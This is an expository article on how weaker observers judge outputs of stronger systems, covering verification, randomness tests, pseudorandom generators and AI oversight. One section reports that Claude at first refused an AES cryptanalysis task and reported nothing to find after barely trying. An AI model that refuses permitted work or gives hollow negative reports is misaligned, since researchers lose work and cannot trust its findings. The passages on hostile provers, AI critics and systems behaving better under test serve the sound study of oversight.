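# How limited observers judge the outputs of far more capable systems: output that looks random, unlimited or impossible to check

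## What makes an observer weaker than the system it judges

A bounded observer is a judge with a fixed limit on time, memory or computing power. It may be a person, a committee or a small program. Such an observer cannot simply redo the work of a much stronger system. Computability theory and cryptography have studied for decades what it can still find out about that system's output. The question became practical when AI systems started to produce proofs, programs and plans that the people receiving them could not have made.

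Computer scientists describe this situation as an interaction between an untrusted prover and a weaker but trusted verifier. The prover makes a claim and supplies evidence for it, and the verifier can accept the claim, reject it or withhold judgement. Withholding judgement is often the right choice. For example, someone who has watched a program run for an hour has learned very little about whether it will ever stop.

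The prover's advantage may lie in time, memory, skill or knowledge, and a party can have one of these without the others. For example, a laptop that multiplies two large secret primes already has the factors, while a data centre given only the product may need days to find them. Which party is weaker therefore depends on the task and on the information each one has.

### Random, unlimited, impossible to check

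Output from a strong system tends to puzzle a weak observer because it looks random, seems to come from unlimited power, or seems impossible to check. Each impression depends on both the output and the observer, and we need a fixed definition of a computer to separate the two.

The standard model of computation is the Turing machine, which Alan Turing described in 1936. It has a tape of cells, a head that reads one cell at a time, and a finite table of rules. For a given state of the machine and symbol under the head, a rule specifies what the head writes, which way it moves and which state comes next. With enough tape and time, a Turing machine can run any program that an ordinary computer can, so a theorem about what Turing machines can compute also applies to laptops and data centres.

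The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs the string and stops. A string of a million zeros has very low complexity. Once the programming language is fixed, a string's complexity is the same for every observer, but whether the string looks random depends on what the observer knows and can compute. A thousand digits from deep inside π look random to a reader who doesn't know where they came from, yet a short program prints them. Cryptographers produce such strings on purpose with pseudorandom generators, which are short deterministic rules whose output no observer with limited computing power can distinguish from random strings.

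When a system seems unlimited, that impression mostly reflects the limits of the observer's own ability. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, says he would guess the same next move for the world chess champion Garry Kasparov as for a lesser grandmaster, because his own chess is too weak to tell the two apart. If two systems can easily answer the hardest question a judge can ask, the judge cannot rank them, let alone say whether either has a limit.

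Whether a system does anything that no Turing machine can do is still a matter of fact. *How to acknowledge hypercomputation?* (Leitsch, Schachner and Svozil, 2007) defines a strong "hypercomputer" as a system that does. The classic example of such a task is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. Suppose a program H always output the right answer. One could then write a program D that takes the text of any program, uses H to find out what that program does when given its own text, and does the opposite, looping forever if H outputs "stops" and stopping if H outputs "runs forever". When D is given its own text, whatever H outputs about D is wrong, so H cannot exist. A halting oracle, a hypothetical device that answers the question correctly for every program and input, would therefore exceed every computer anyone knows how to build.

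"Impossible to check" is the hardest of the three to define, because the barrier is sometimes absolute and sometimes only a limit on the observer's resources. Leitsch and colleagues prove that there is an absolute barrier for any problem like halting, where a machine can eventually confirm every "yes" but no machine can decide all cases. For such a problem, no computable formula limits how long the proof of a "yes" may have to be, given the length of the question. If there were such a formula, a program could decide the problem by testing every possible proof up to that length. Claims that a program runs forever are even harder to check, because no proof system can prove all the true ones.

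Most cases are milder because the evidence exists and is finite. Whether the observer can check it depends on how long checking takes and what the prover provides.

### What a check costs

Complexity theorists measure a method's running time by how the number of steps grows with the length of the input, n. A method runs in polynomial time if the number grows like n², or any other fixed power of n, and in exponential time if it grows like 2ⁿ. At n = 100, n² is 10,000 and 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰. A machine that does a billion steps a second would take ten microseconds to finish n² steps and about 40 trillion years to finish 2ⁿ.

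P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some method solves in polynomial time. NP is the class where every "yes" has a piece of evidence, a certificate, that a verifier can check in polynomial time. Everything in P is also in NP, since a verifier that can solve the problem needs no certificate. Nobody knows whether the two classes are the same, which is the P versus NP question. *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* (Adams, 2026) lists some NP-complete problems, the hardest in NP, such as planning a round trip through many cities or finding values that make a logical formula true. A polynomial-time method for any one of them would give a polynomial-time method for everything in NP.

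If a prover claims that there is a round trip under 1,000 miles, it can give the trip itself as a certificate, and the observer can check it by adding up the distances. The claim that no round trip is under 1,000 miles covers every possible trip, and nobody knows a short certificate for it in general. An observer can therefore find it easy to check one of a prover's claims and have no practical way to check the opposite claim from the same prover.

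Adams uses computational hardness to argue against talk of godlike AI. Complexity theory classifies a problem by the best method that could exist, so its limits apply to a superhuman solver as well as a person. This is a fair objection to the impression of unlimited power, but it is weaker than it sounds because many of these limits depend on the unproved conjecture that P and NP differ. The limits also describe how the required computation grows with the size of the problem, so a strong enough solver may still solve a particular case.

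Factoring shows how much harder it can be to find an answer than to check it. According to Scientific American, the company RSA Security published a list of challenge numbers in 1991, each the product of two secret primes. One of them, RSA-896, has 896 bits, or 270 decimal digits. Stephen Weis of the AI company Anthropic factored it on September 19, 2026 with the company's model Claude, which adapted existing software to run on graphics processors (GPUs). The search took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, according to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026), which is equivalent to some 1,100 GPUs running continuously.

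*RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the number and its two factors of 135 digits each, which anyone can check by multiplying them. Long multiplication takes 135 × 135 = 18,225 single-digit products, which a phone can do almost instantly and a patient person could do by hand in about five hours, plus the additions. The verifier doesn't need an opinion about Claude, Weis or the software. Eric Lu had set an earlier record that same month by publishing a factor of the 862-bit RSA-260. Whether that factor was right didn't depend on his account of his method, which at first was little more than a remark about pencil and paper that Scientific American took to be dubious and perhaps a joke.

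The gap also widens as the numbers get larger. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks factoring records, extrapolates that a 2048-bit number, the size in common use, would be about 35 billion times harder to factor than RSA-896 by the same method. Multiplying the factors back together would take only about five times as many digit products. The comparison covers only published methods on ordinary computers, and nobody has proved that factoring has to be slow.

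The same example shows what makes a check a good one. Suppose a hurried verifier looked only at the last three digits. Weis's factors end in 919 and 489, and 919 × 489 = 449,391; RSA-896 does end in 391. This shortcut has completeness, meaning that an honest prover can get a true claim accepted. It lacks soundness, which requires that a false claim gets through only with small probability, whatever the prover does. Anyone can write down two long numbers ending in 919 and 489. The full multiplication has both properties, provided the verifier also makes sure that neither factor is 1. (It does not show that the factors are prime, but fast tests exist for that.)

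A test can be sound even if a false claim has a small chance of passing. Leitsch and colleagues describe a test for the claim that two networks of points and lines differ in structure, and are not the same network with its points relabelled. The verifier secretly picks one of the two, shuffles its labels and asks the prover which one it was. A strong enough prover can always tell if the networks differ, but it can only guess if they are the same, because the shuffled copy could have come from either. Its chance of guessing correctly in twenty rounds is less than one in a million, however much computing power it has.

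### Whether checking is easier in general

Many people generalize from cases like these that verification is easier than generation. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the examples of a sudoku, which is slow to solve but trivial to check, and a site like Instagram, which takes a team years to write although anyone can quickly see whether it works. The AI safety researcher Jan Leike applies the rule to oversight in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. People are bad at finding bugs in a large body of code, but if a second language model points to a suspected bug, they can decide whether it is real much more easily than they could have found it themselves.

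Critics object that the examples are selected. NP is by definition the class of problems whose solutions can be checked quickly, so the fact that checking is easier than finding within NP is little evidence about other problems. Elsewhere, checking can be harder than finding. For example, a program that halts can be written in one line, but verifying that an arbitrary program halts is the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve in general.

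Defenders reply that a judge seldom has to rule on arbitrary cases. A customer who wants a program that halts can reject one whose behaviour is obscure and ask for a plainer one. This seems right, but it works only when the customer can see that something may be wrong. A hostile prover would look for a program that seems certain to halt but doesn't, and the customer's method has to catch every such program.

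Another, more formal reply is that for a fixed yes-or-no problem, checking an answer never has to take more resources than finding it, because the verifier can ignore the evidence and run the finding method itself. This is true but useless to a bounded observer, which turned to a prover because it lacked the resources to run that method.

Much of the disagreement depends on which claim the observer is checking. "This line has a security hole" is usually easy to confirm, if necessary by carrying out the attack. "This code has no security hole" is harder to confirm because it covers every input, and the verifier has to check all of the code while an attacker can concentrate on one part. Leike suggests using AI systems to point out flaws, which turns some of the second kind of work into the first. But repeatedly finding and fixing flaws never proves that none are left. The process ends when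 the critics stop finding flaws, and the value of that result depends on how good and how honest they are.

How many misses the judge can tolerate also matters. Reviewing a paper is easier than writing one partly because nobody expects the reviewer to catch every error. A decent chance of catching fraud may be enough to deter it in routine delegation, but it would not be enough for a single irreversible decision.

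There is little evidence on how often flaws are hard to recognise even after someone points them out. In the Underhanded C Contest, programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and laypeople can quickly recognise at least some of the winning tricks once someone explains them, which is mildly encouraging. But flaws that nobody could recognise would not appear on any list of examples, so their absence proves little. It would be more informative to look for flaws that take an expert ten hours to confirm after someone has pointed them out, and then for flaws that take a hundred.

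In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, uses household goods to argue that verification is not easy. He expects his keyboard, refrigerator and water bottle to have defects that buyers never detected. If verification were easy, he argues, delegation would be viable in some deep and general sense, and he doubts that it is. He attributes the easy-verification view to Paul Christiano, also an alignment researcher, though other readers dispute the attribution. They also point out that saying a product is easy to check is different from saying it is easier to check than to make. Someone who cannot build a refrigerator can still tell that the milk stays cold. Wentworth's example weakens the first claim but leaves the second mostly intact. The first claim matters more for a bounded observer, because a check can take a thousandth of the work of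 the search and still be more than the observer can do.

### Predicting the winner but not the moves

When no certificate is available, an observer can sometimes wait and judge the outcome. The reasoning behind this is named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who found that he could not write a convincing story about a character far more intelligent than himself. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, explains it with Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could predict each of Deep Blue's moves could play as well as Deep Blue by making the predicted moves. So its programmers, who could not play at that level, could not predict its moves unaided, but they could predict that it would probably win.

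An observer can be unsure of every move a chess program will make and still be fairly sure that it will win. Arbital illustrates this with an imaginary player. Suppose an observer assigns a probability to each move Deep Blue might make next, such as 5% to each of twenty legal moves, and "RandomBlue" picks its moves at random with exactly those probabilities. The observer's forecast of the next move is the same for both players, but the observer expects Deep Blue to easily beat most opponents and RandomBlue to lose to them. An unlikely move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder, while one by Deep Blue suggests that the program found something better than the observer had seen, because it plays the move it rates highest. The observer can hold its beliefs about Deep Blue's moves alongside its beliefs about the result only because it lacks the computing power to follow its own move probabilities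 through to the end of the game.

The principle does not hold in very simple, closed games. In noughts and crosses, an ordinary adult knows the best play, and a more intelligent player cannot improve on it.

A spectator can judge chess players by their results, and needs only to recognise checkmate and count the wins. If two players were equally strong and never drew, one or the other would win all ten games of a match by luck only about once in five hundred matches. But chess is unusually easy to judge this way, because a game ends within hours, players can play as many games as they like, and the rules settle who won and what each player is trying to do.

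The method is weaker when any of these is missing. A treatment against ageing might do harm that shows only decades after the decision to use it. Short records often miss rare failures. A system that fails once in 10,000 uses has about a 90% chance of getting through 1,000 trials without a failure, and it takes roughly 30,000 trials without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in 10,000. Even that confidence is justified only if the trials resemble later use, and they may not if the prover behaves better under test. Confidence that a capable system will reach its goal also helps little when the observer is wrong about the goal or when the harm is a side effect.

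Sometimes the observer has the result but still cannot tell whether it is good. A customer who pays a contractor to build an app feature can run it and see that it works, but a security hole in the same code changes nothing on the screen until somebody exploits it.

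## Testing whether a sequence is random

A long string of bits might be an encrypted message, the digits of a constant or plain noise. An observer usually wants to know about the process that produced it, but often has only the string to examine. Falk and Konold (1997), in *Making Sense of Randomness*, point out that "random" can describe either the process or the string. A process is random if nobody can predict its outcomes, and a string is random if it has no pattern. A fair coin will occasionally produce a patterned string, while a deterministic program can print one that seems to have no pattern.

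### Judging by eye

Most people start by looking at the string, and they tend to expect too many switches. A fair coin switches between heads and tails about half the time, but people find a sequence most random when it switches about 60% of the time. Falk and Konold collected studies going back to 1960 and found rates near 60% in almost all of them, both when people made up sequences and when they judged them.

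In Falk and Konold's first experiment, 97 people rated how likely it was that sequences of 21 symbols came from flipping a fair coin. The sequences switched between the two symbols at rates from 10% to 100%, and the average rating peaked at rates of 60 to 70%. Another 80 people memorised the same sequences, and the time they needed correlated at 0.94 with the randomness ratings. Entropy, here a measure of how unpredictable each symbol is given the one before, correlated with the ratings at 0.63. Falk and Konold conclude that people try to encode a sequence in their heads and call it random when they fail. The correlations are based on only ten group averages, which hide most of the differences between individuals, so they would probably be much lower for single judges.

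Griffiths, Daniels and colleagues, in *Subjective randomness as statistical inference*, treat the judgement as a weighing of evidence. Their measure of how random a string x looks is

log P(x | random process) − log P(x | regular process).

If the "regular processes" included every computer program, this would be roughly the Kolmogorov complexity of x minus its length. People recognise far fewer regularities, which is why the digits of π look random to them. Griffiths and colleagues had 40 students classify 128 sequences of eight coin flips as random or not. Students who saw the whole sequence were sensitive to repetition, to mirror symmetry and to a second half that duplicated the first. Those who saw one flip at a time still detected duplication but not symmetry, which is harder to notice because it requires recalling the flips in reverse. The same sequence can therefore look more or less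 random depending on what the observer has to remember.

People also preferred switching in experiments that an AI system designed and ran. In *Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation* (Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026), 359 people made 23,104 choices about which of two sequences seemed more random. About 66% of the time, they favoured sequences that switched more often than chance. The system had picked the pairs to separate rival theories, so the figure may not hold for ordinary coin flips, but the direction agrees with the older work. One exception is *LT^2C^2* (2013), where the sequences that participants made up switched 51% of the time, although some short blocks of symbols still came up too often. Griffiths and colleagues cite another exception, a 1986 study in which teaching people the statistics of random sequences removed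 their biases.

The bias matters more in longer strings. Twenty-one flips of a fair coin have 20 chances to switch between heads and tails, and they produce 14 or more switches about 6% of the time, so a sequence that people find ideal is not unusual. With 1,000 chances to switch, a fair coin gives about 500 switches, with a standard deviation of 16. A string with 600 switches would look random to most people but would be more than six standard deviations above the mean.

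### Counting, compressing and predicting

Counting switches is an example of a statistical test. The observer chooses a quantity in advance, measures it in the string, and works out how often a fair coin would give a value at least that extreme. In a million fair bits, the number of ones averages 500,000, with a standard deviation of 500. A string with 503,000 ones is six standard deviations above the average, and a fair coin produces a deviation that large about once in 500 million strings of that length.

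Failing a statistical test badly enough is strong evidence that a sequence didn't come from a fair coin, but passing shows only that it lacks the defect that test looks for. Falk and Konold give the example OOXXOOXX..., which switches half the time and so passes a test that counts switches. Running more tests helps, but a fair coin will fail about one in a hundred tests at the 1% level, so an observer who runs hundreds of them needs a stricter threshold.

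The next step is to try to compress the string. Any decent compressor would shorten a long run of OOXX, and a simple count shows how strong this is as evidence against randomness. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the count for programs that mark their own end, so that no program is the beginning of another. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but at most 2ⁿ⁻ᶜ such programs of length n − c or less, and each program outputs at most one string. So at most a fraction 2⁻ᶜ of all n-bit strings can be compressed by c bits or more. For c = 20 that is less than one in a million, whether the string has a thousand bits or a billion.

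The observer has to fix the programming language or compressor before seeing the string. Otherwise someone could invent a language in which a one-bit command outputs that string. Then a short program that outputs the string proves that the string has structure, and anyone can check this by running the program. The program doesn't quite prove that the source was regular, because a fair coin could land heads a million times in a row. But in the formula of Griffiths and colleagues, when every program is allowed, each bit by which the program is shorter than the string doubles the odds in favour of a regular source.

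The observer can also try to predict each bit from the ones before it. A method that is right 51% of the time over a million bits is 20 standard deviations above chance, but the same success rate over a thousand bits could easily be luck. A successful predictor can be used to compress the sequence, because a file has to record only where the predictions go wrong. With a 51% predictor, a good code could record those errors in about 290 fewer bits than the original million.

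If counting, compression and prediction all find nothing, the observer knows only that these methods, with this much computing time, found nothing.

### Why nobody can certify randomness

One might hope to do better by demanding that the string pass every test. But for any string y, "is different from y" is a test that almost every string passes and y fails, so nothing would count as random. In 1966 the mathematician Per Martin-Löf solved this problem by allowing only tests that a program can carry out. His definition applies to infinite sequences. In terms of Kolmogorov complexity K, a sequence is Martin-Löf random if there is a constant c such that, for every n,

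K(first n bits) ≥ n − c.

A sequence is random in this sense if no program that prints an opening stretch of it, however long, is shorter than that stretch by more than a fixed number of bits. No program can print the whole of such a sequence. The digits of π do not qualify, because a program can print them. In 1951 the computing pioneer John von Neumann joked that anyone who makes random digits by arithmetic is "in a state of sin".

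Nobody can use this definition as a procedure, even for a finite string. Szabo (2001), in *Absolute Compression and True Randomness*, describes the obvious attempt, which is to run every program shorter than the string for a fixed number of steps and see whether any prints it. For a string of just 60 bits there are about 10¹⁸ such programs, and a machine trying a billion a second would need 36 years. If a program prints the string, the search has found a pattern, but if none does, even a faster machine could not always prove that there is no pattern. A program that is still running might print the string later, and because of the halting problem there is no general way to rule this out. *Kolmogorov complexity in perspective* (2008) describes the result as approximation from above: with more time the search finds shorter programs and eventually reaches the shortest, but no one can calculate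 when that has happened.

Where the search fails to show that a string is random, a proof can succeed for at most a finite number of strings. In the 1970s, the mathematician Gregory Chaitin published a theorem that applies to any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic and whose theorems a program can list. For each such system, there is a number L such that the system cannot prove "K(x) > L" for any string x, where K(x) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x.

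If the system could prove such statements for arbitrarily large L, a program could go through the system's proofs one by one, stop at the first proof that some string y has complexity above L, and print y. This program would contain the system's rules, the search instructions and the number L, which takes only about log₂ L bits to write down. For a large enough L, the whole program would therefore be shorter than L bits. But it prints y, so the complexity of y would be less than L. The system could prove this too by following the program's run step by step, and it would then have proved two contradictory statements.

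*Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) suggests that the usual axioms of set theory might take 5,000 bits. Writing down L = 6,000 adds 13 bits, so a program of little more than 5,013 bits would print a string that provably needs more than 6,000 bits. *Around Kolmogorov complexity* (2015) gives a rougher and safer estimate that L is at most 100,000 for most natural choices of system and programming language.

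If someone tosses a coin a million times, the counting bound puts the chance that the result has a complexity of 100,000 or less at under 2⁻⁹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. They can be virtually certain that the string has no short description, but standard set theory cannot prove it. *On Constructivity and the Rosser Property* (2016) notes that a suitable L can be calculated from a formal system's rules, but that no algorithm can take any such system and return a string whose complexity is above L.

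Someone who produces a string by tossing a coin knows its source, and this knowledge is usually the best evidence that the string is random, though it isn't proof. Szabo observes that confidence in physical sources such as radioactive decay rests on physicists' statistical tests, which are extensive but imperfect. An observer who receives the string from an untrusted prover can't rely on knowledge of its source.

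### Strings that only look random

Cryptographers have a weaker requirement, which a deterministic program may be able to meet. A pseudorandom generator G stretches a short random seed s of k bits into a longer string of n bits. Let D be any test that runs in polynomial time and outputs 1 or 0, and let u be a string of n truly random bits. Finzi and colleagues, whose own subject is epiplexity, the amount of structure that an observer with a given computing budget can extract from data, define G as pseudorandom if every such D satisfies

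| Pr[D(G(s)) = 1] − Pr[D(u) = 1] | < negl(k).

The left side is the distinguishing advantage, which measures how differently the test behaves on generated strings and truly random ones. It ranges from 0, for a test that ignores its input, to 1, for a test that always tells the two apart. The negl(k) on the right stands for a quantity that shrinks faster than 1 divided by any fixed power of k.

AES, the most widely used block cipher, is a practical example. It uses a secret 128-bit key to scramble blocks of 128 bits. If the key is the seed and the cipher scrambles the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, the first 7,813 blocks give about a million bits. Their Kolmogorov complexity is tiny compared with their length, because a program needs only the seed, the code for AES and a counter to produce them. Nobody has published a feasible test that distinguishes such a string from coin tosses.

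An observer with unlimited computing power could distinguish the generator's output from a random string by trying every seed. If a seed reproduces the string, the string almost certainly came from the generator, since only 2¹²⁸ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible strings have a seed. There are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ seeds, so trying them all at 10¹⁸ a second would take about 10¹³ years, several hundred times the age of the universe. A one-year search would have roughly a one in ten trillion chance of finding the right seed, which is why the definition allows a negligible advantage instead of none.

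The computer scientist Andrew Yao showed in 1982 that a generator passes every polynomial-time test of randomness exactly when no polynomial-time method predicts its next bit noticeably better than a coin toss. One direction is easy, because a good predictor is itself a test. For the other, suppose that a test's chance of outputting 1 differs by ε between truly random n-bit strings and generated ones. If we replace the bits of a truly random string with generated ones, one at a time from the left, the n replacements together change that chance by ε, so at least one of them must change it by ε/n or more. At that position the test distinguishes the generator's real next bit from a random one, and a predictor can use this to guess the bit with probability at least ½ + ε/n. For a million bits and an ε of 10%, the predictor's edge over a coin toss may be only one in ten million, which is small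 but not negligible in the technical sense.

Yao's theorem applies only if every feasible predictor fails, so an observer who has tried only a few cannot rely on it. Nobody has proved that a pseudorandom generator exists. If P equalled NP, a polynomial-time method could find a generator's seed, because anyone can check a proposed seed quickly. Proving even one generator secure would therefore settle P versus NP, which was still open in early December 2026. A proof that P and NP differ might not be enough to show that secure generators exist, because it would show only that some cases are hard, and a generator must be hard to break for nearly every seed. The definition of a pseudorandom generator also concerns seeds of growing length, so strictly it does not apply to AES with a fixed 128-bit key, and confidence in AES comes mostly from 25 years of failed attacks.

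Whether a sequence looks random also depends on what the attacker knows. If a programmer seeds the generator with the time in milliseconds and the attacker knows the day, only 86.4 million seeds are possible, and a laptop can try them all almost instantly.

### Weaknesses that AI found in 2026

A string that looks random today may stop looking random when someone discovers a better test. AI systems made several such discoveries in 2026. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes attacks by the company's model Claude Mythos Preview. The clearest case is its attack on LEA, a cipher for low-power devices that scrambles its input in 24 rounds. Researchers often study versions with fewer rounds, and the best earlier attack on 13 rounds took 2⁸⁶ steps. The model found one that recovers the key in under an hour on a desktop computer. Anyone with the key can reproduce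 the output, so 13-round LEA output that no one could in practice tell from noise became easy to recognise.

The results on stronger ciphers were modest. The model made the best attack on 7 of the 10 rounds of AES 200 to 800 times faster, but the attack still needs the encryptions of 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages. It does not work on the full cipher, so a million bits from full AES look as random as before. On Salsa20, a cipher designed to produce long pseudorandom streams, the gain was less than tenfold.

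The history of the AES result is a warning about negative findings. Claude at first would not work on the problem, claiming that nobody could improve on the known attacks, and its first runs ended with messages that there was nothing easy to find. Those early reports were weak evidence about AES, because Claude had hardly tried. After a researcher told it to look for genuinely new ideas, it had the main idea for the attack within days.

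Anyone can check a claimed attack that runs to completion on an ordinary computer. For LEA, the researchers could pick a random key and see whether the program recovered it. They could do the same for an attack on the smallest version of HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, where the model cut the expected number of steps from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸. But nobody can run the AES attack, and two researchers, neither an expert in cryptography, needed nearly a month to become confident in what the model had found in a week. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, draws the same contrast. It adds that a computer-checked proof would help with the AES result only if human experts checked that the theorem stated the right thing.

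*Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that AI agents working with cryptographers found a cheaper way to factor the 1024-bit keys used in public-key encryption, but that keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure. The security of some pseudorandom generators depends directly on the difficulty of factoring, so such progress can affect them too.

On December 5, Anthropic and its competitor OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that unreleased models at both companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods, but said the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, "have always existed", pose no immediate threat to the public, and do not affect the newer standards designed to resist quantum computers. VandeHei (2026), in *The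 NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, adds that the companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

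## Judging a long output by a short program that produces it

A strong system can show that a random-looking sequence has a pattern by giving a short program that produces it, and running the program can be far easier than finding it. Silva (2026), in *The program is still there*, describes OMNIS, a search engine for short programs behind number sequences. One test sequence came from Rule 30, a cellular automaton in which a row of cells switch between 0 and 1 by a fixed rule about their neighbours. If the row starts with a single 1, the middle cell goes through a chaotic series of values. OMNIS found a program of 74.5 bits, in its own instruction set, that prints the first 500 of them. A verifier who has the program can print all 500 almost instantly, but a blind search through the roughly 3 × 10²² programs of that length, at a billion a second, could take more than 800,000 years. OMNIS took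 less than ten minutes because its search strategies build in knowledge of how such programs are put together. Silva proves that, under certain conditions, each bit of such knowledge can at most halve the remaining search.

### Running the program

The most thorough check is to run the program to the end, which confirms every symbol but requires the full running time. An untrusted program might never stop, so the observer should ask for the number of steps in advance and reject the program if it exceeds that number. The observer should also check that the program is shorter than the sequence, because a program can produce any sequence by listing it. A full run does not show that the sequence came from this program or that the program is the shortest one that produces it. By Chaitin's theorem, nobody can prove that a program is the shortest once it exceeds a certain length.

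If a full run takes too long, the observer can stop at a chosen point, but the program may go wrong after that. Ganeshan (2026), in *Where Induction Runs Out*, uses the term "deceptive prefix" for an opening stretch that fits a simpler rule than the whole sequence. For example, the block 0101010 repeated forever alternates for seven terms and breaks the pattern at the eighth. Ganeshan tested 20,000 sequences from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS) for recurrences, which are rules that compute each term from the few before it. Of the sequences whose opening terms fitted a recurrence, 90% fitted none at full length. The sequences had only a few dozen terms each, so the result applies more to short checks than to long ones.

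Withholding some terms from whoever is looking for the program helps the observer judge the result. OMNIS counts a discovery only if the program is shorter than the terms it reproduces and the search also predicts a block of later terms that were withheld. For Rule 30, it was given 375 values and correctly predicted the next 125. Random guessing would get all 125 right with probability 2⁻¹²⁵. Of 3,914 sequences, many of them duplicates, 2,383 passed both tests. In another 17 cases, the program compressed the visible terms but the prediction failed. As a control, Silva shuffled the terms of 201 irregular sequences, and none of them passed. A prover that has already seen the whole sequence can't be tested this way, so the observer has to rely on the program's length.

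Showing that a program is right for every term of an endless sequence takes a proof, because any run checks only finitely many terms. *OEIS-Equiv* (Lin and Chen, 2026) collects 200 pairs of programs that agree on every input from 0 to 200 and on six larger ones up to 5,001. Each pair comes with a proof of 9 to 1,012 lines, checked by the proof checker Lean, that the two programs agree on all inputs. Six language models, working without tools, each proved agreement for at most 3 of the 200 pairs, while one-line scripts of standard automated tactics did so for 21. The six did not include the leading closed models, and none could test its attempts in Lean and correct them, so the result doesn't show that AI can't produce such proofs.

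### Jumping to a distant digit

For some sequences, a formula lets the observer check a distant position without computing everything before it. The best-known case is π. According to *History of the formulas and algorithms for pi* (2008), the brothers Jonathan and Peter Borwein claimed in 1989 that computing a single binary digit of π could not be easier than computing all the earlier ones. A few years later Peter Borwein, with David Bailey and Simon Plouffe, found a formula that refuted this. Kristensen and Mathiasen (2022), in *BBP-type formulas*, give it as

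π = Σ (1/16ᵏ) × [4/(8k+1) − 2/(8k+4) − 1/(8k+5) − 1/(8k+6)], summed over k = 0, 1, 2, ...

The powers of 16 make it possible to pick out single hexadecimal (base 16) digits, each worth four bits. Zudilin (2024), in *A BBP-style computation for π in base 5*, explains the method with a simpler number, the natural logarithm of 2, which equals the sum of 1/(n × 2ⁿ) over n = 1, 2, 3, .... Multiplying the sum by 2ᵈ moves the binary point d places to the right, so the fractional part of the result holds the binary digits after position d. For n up to d, each term becomes 2ᵈ⁻ⁿ/n, and its fractional part depends only on the remainder when 2ᵈ⁻ⁿ is divided by n. Repeated squaring gives that remainder quickly, without writing out the huge power. The terms after d shrink so fast that a few are enough.

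For d = 10, the fractional parts of the first ten terms add up to 2.698, and dropping the whole number leaves 0.698. The later terms add 0.084, which brings the total to about 0.783. In binary this is 0.11001..., so digits 11 to 15 are 1, 1, 0, 0, 1.

Record-setters use the same method to check digits of π. *A Fast Self-correcting π Algorithm* (2019) describes the check on a computation of 31.4 trillion decimal digits, or about 26 trillion hexadecimal ones. The checkers computed 48 hexadecimal digits near the end, 29 of which overlapped with the record value. Random digits would match in all 29 places with a probability of about 10⁻³⁵. With the formula above, such a check needs about 10¹⁴ fractions and about 45 squarings for each, which would take nearly two months at a billion squarings a second. But the fractions can be computed independently, so many machines can share the work, and none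 has to store trillions of digits. In 2010, *The Two Quadrillionth Bit of Pi is 0!* used a related formula to compute a binary digit far beyond the reach of any complete computation.

A match near the end is good evidence against a calculation error, because an early mistake normally corrupts the digits that follow. But it would not reveal whether a prover had changed one digit in the middle afterwards. *Distant decimals of π* (2017) suggests checking a few digits at random positions. If 1% of the digits were wrong, about 460 random checks would find an error with 99% probability, but they would almost certainly miss a single wrong digit among trillions. Nobody knows a way to verify all the digits that is fundamentally faster than computing π again, so people who want to verify them all usually repeat the computation with a different algorithm.

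The hexadecimal check also doesn't verify the conversion to decimal. Plouffe's *On the computation of the n^th decimal digit of various transcendental numbers* (1996) gives a method for computing single decimal digits, but the method's running time grows like n³ log³ n, and Plouffe considers it more theoretical than practical.

How far an observer can skip ahead in the output depends on the program. The AES generator from the previous section produces each block separately, so anyone with the key can check the trillionth block with a single encryption. When each step depends on the one before and nobody knows a shortcut, the observer has to run every step or use an interactive method that replaces the long computation with a short check.

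### Why a small machine can seem endless

An observer who sees no repetition in a billion outputs can't conclude that the source has no limit. A deterministic machine with k bits of memory and no further input has only 2ᵏ possible states, so it must return to an earlier state within 2ᵏ steps. It then repeats the same cycle forever, because a given state always leads to the same next one. At a billion outputs a second, a machine with 32 bits returns to an earlier state after at most 4.3 seconds. With 64 bits it can take about 585 years, and with 128 bits about 10²² years.

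A counter that adds one at each step takes the maximum time to repeat, but most rules repeat much sooner. A 64-bit machine with a randomly chosen next state for each state would typically repeat after about five billion steps, or five seconds at a billion steps per second.

A lack of repetition is weak evidence that a machine is large. A machine with N states and a fixed table of what to print in each can produce any sequence of N outputs. So if a source prints a billion outputs a second for a year without repeating, that alone doesn't show that it has more than about 55 bits of working memory, which is less than seven bytes.

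An observer who can inspect the machine's memory can detect the cycle without storing every state. The observer runs two copies of the machine, one twice as fast as the other, until their states match. Detecting the cycle from the outputs alone is harder, because a machine can print the same hundred symbols from two different states and then continue differently.

A short program's output doesn't have to repeat if the program's memory can grow. For example, a short program can print the digits of π. Those digits never settle into a repeating cycle, so no machine with a fixed amount of memory can print them forever.

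### Short programs that take a long time to run

A short program is little use as evidence if the observer cannot afford to run it. In 1988 the physicist Charles Bennett proposed a measure of this cost, called logical depth. *Depth as Randomness Deficiency* (2008) defines it as the shortest time in which a program no more than b bits longer than the shortest can produce the string x:

depth_b(x) = min { running time of p : p prints x and |p| ≤ K(x) + b },

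where |p| is the length of p and K(x) is the Kolmogorov complexity of x. The allowance of b bits is there because the very shortest program may be unrepresentative. It might run for a century when another program, three bits longer, takes a second.

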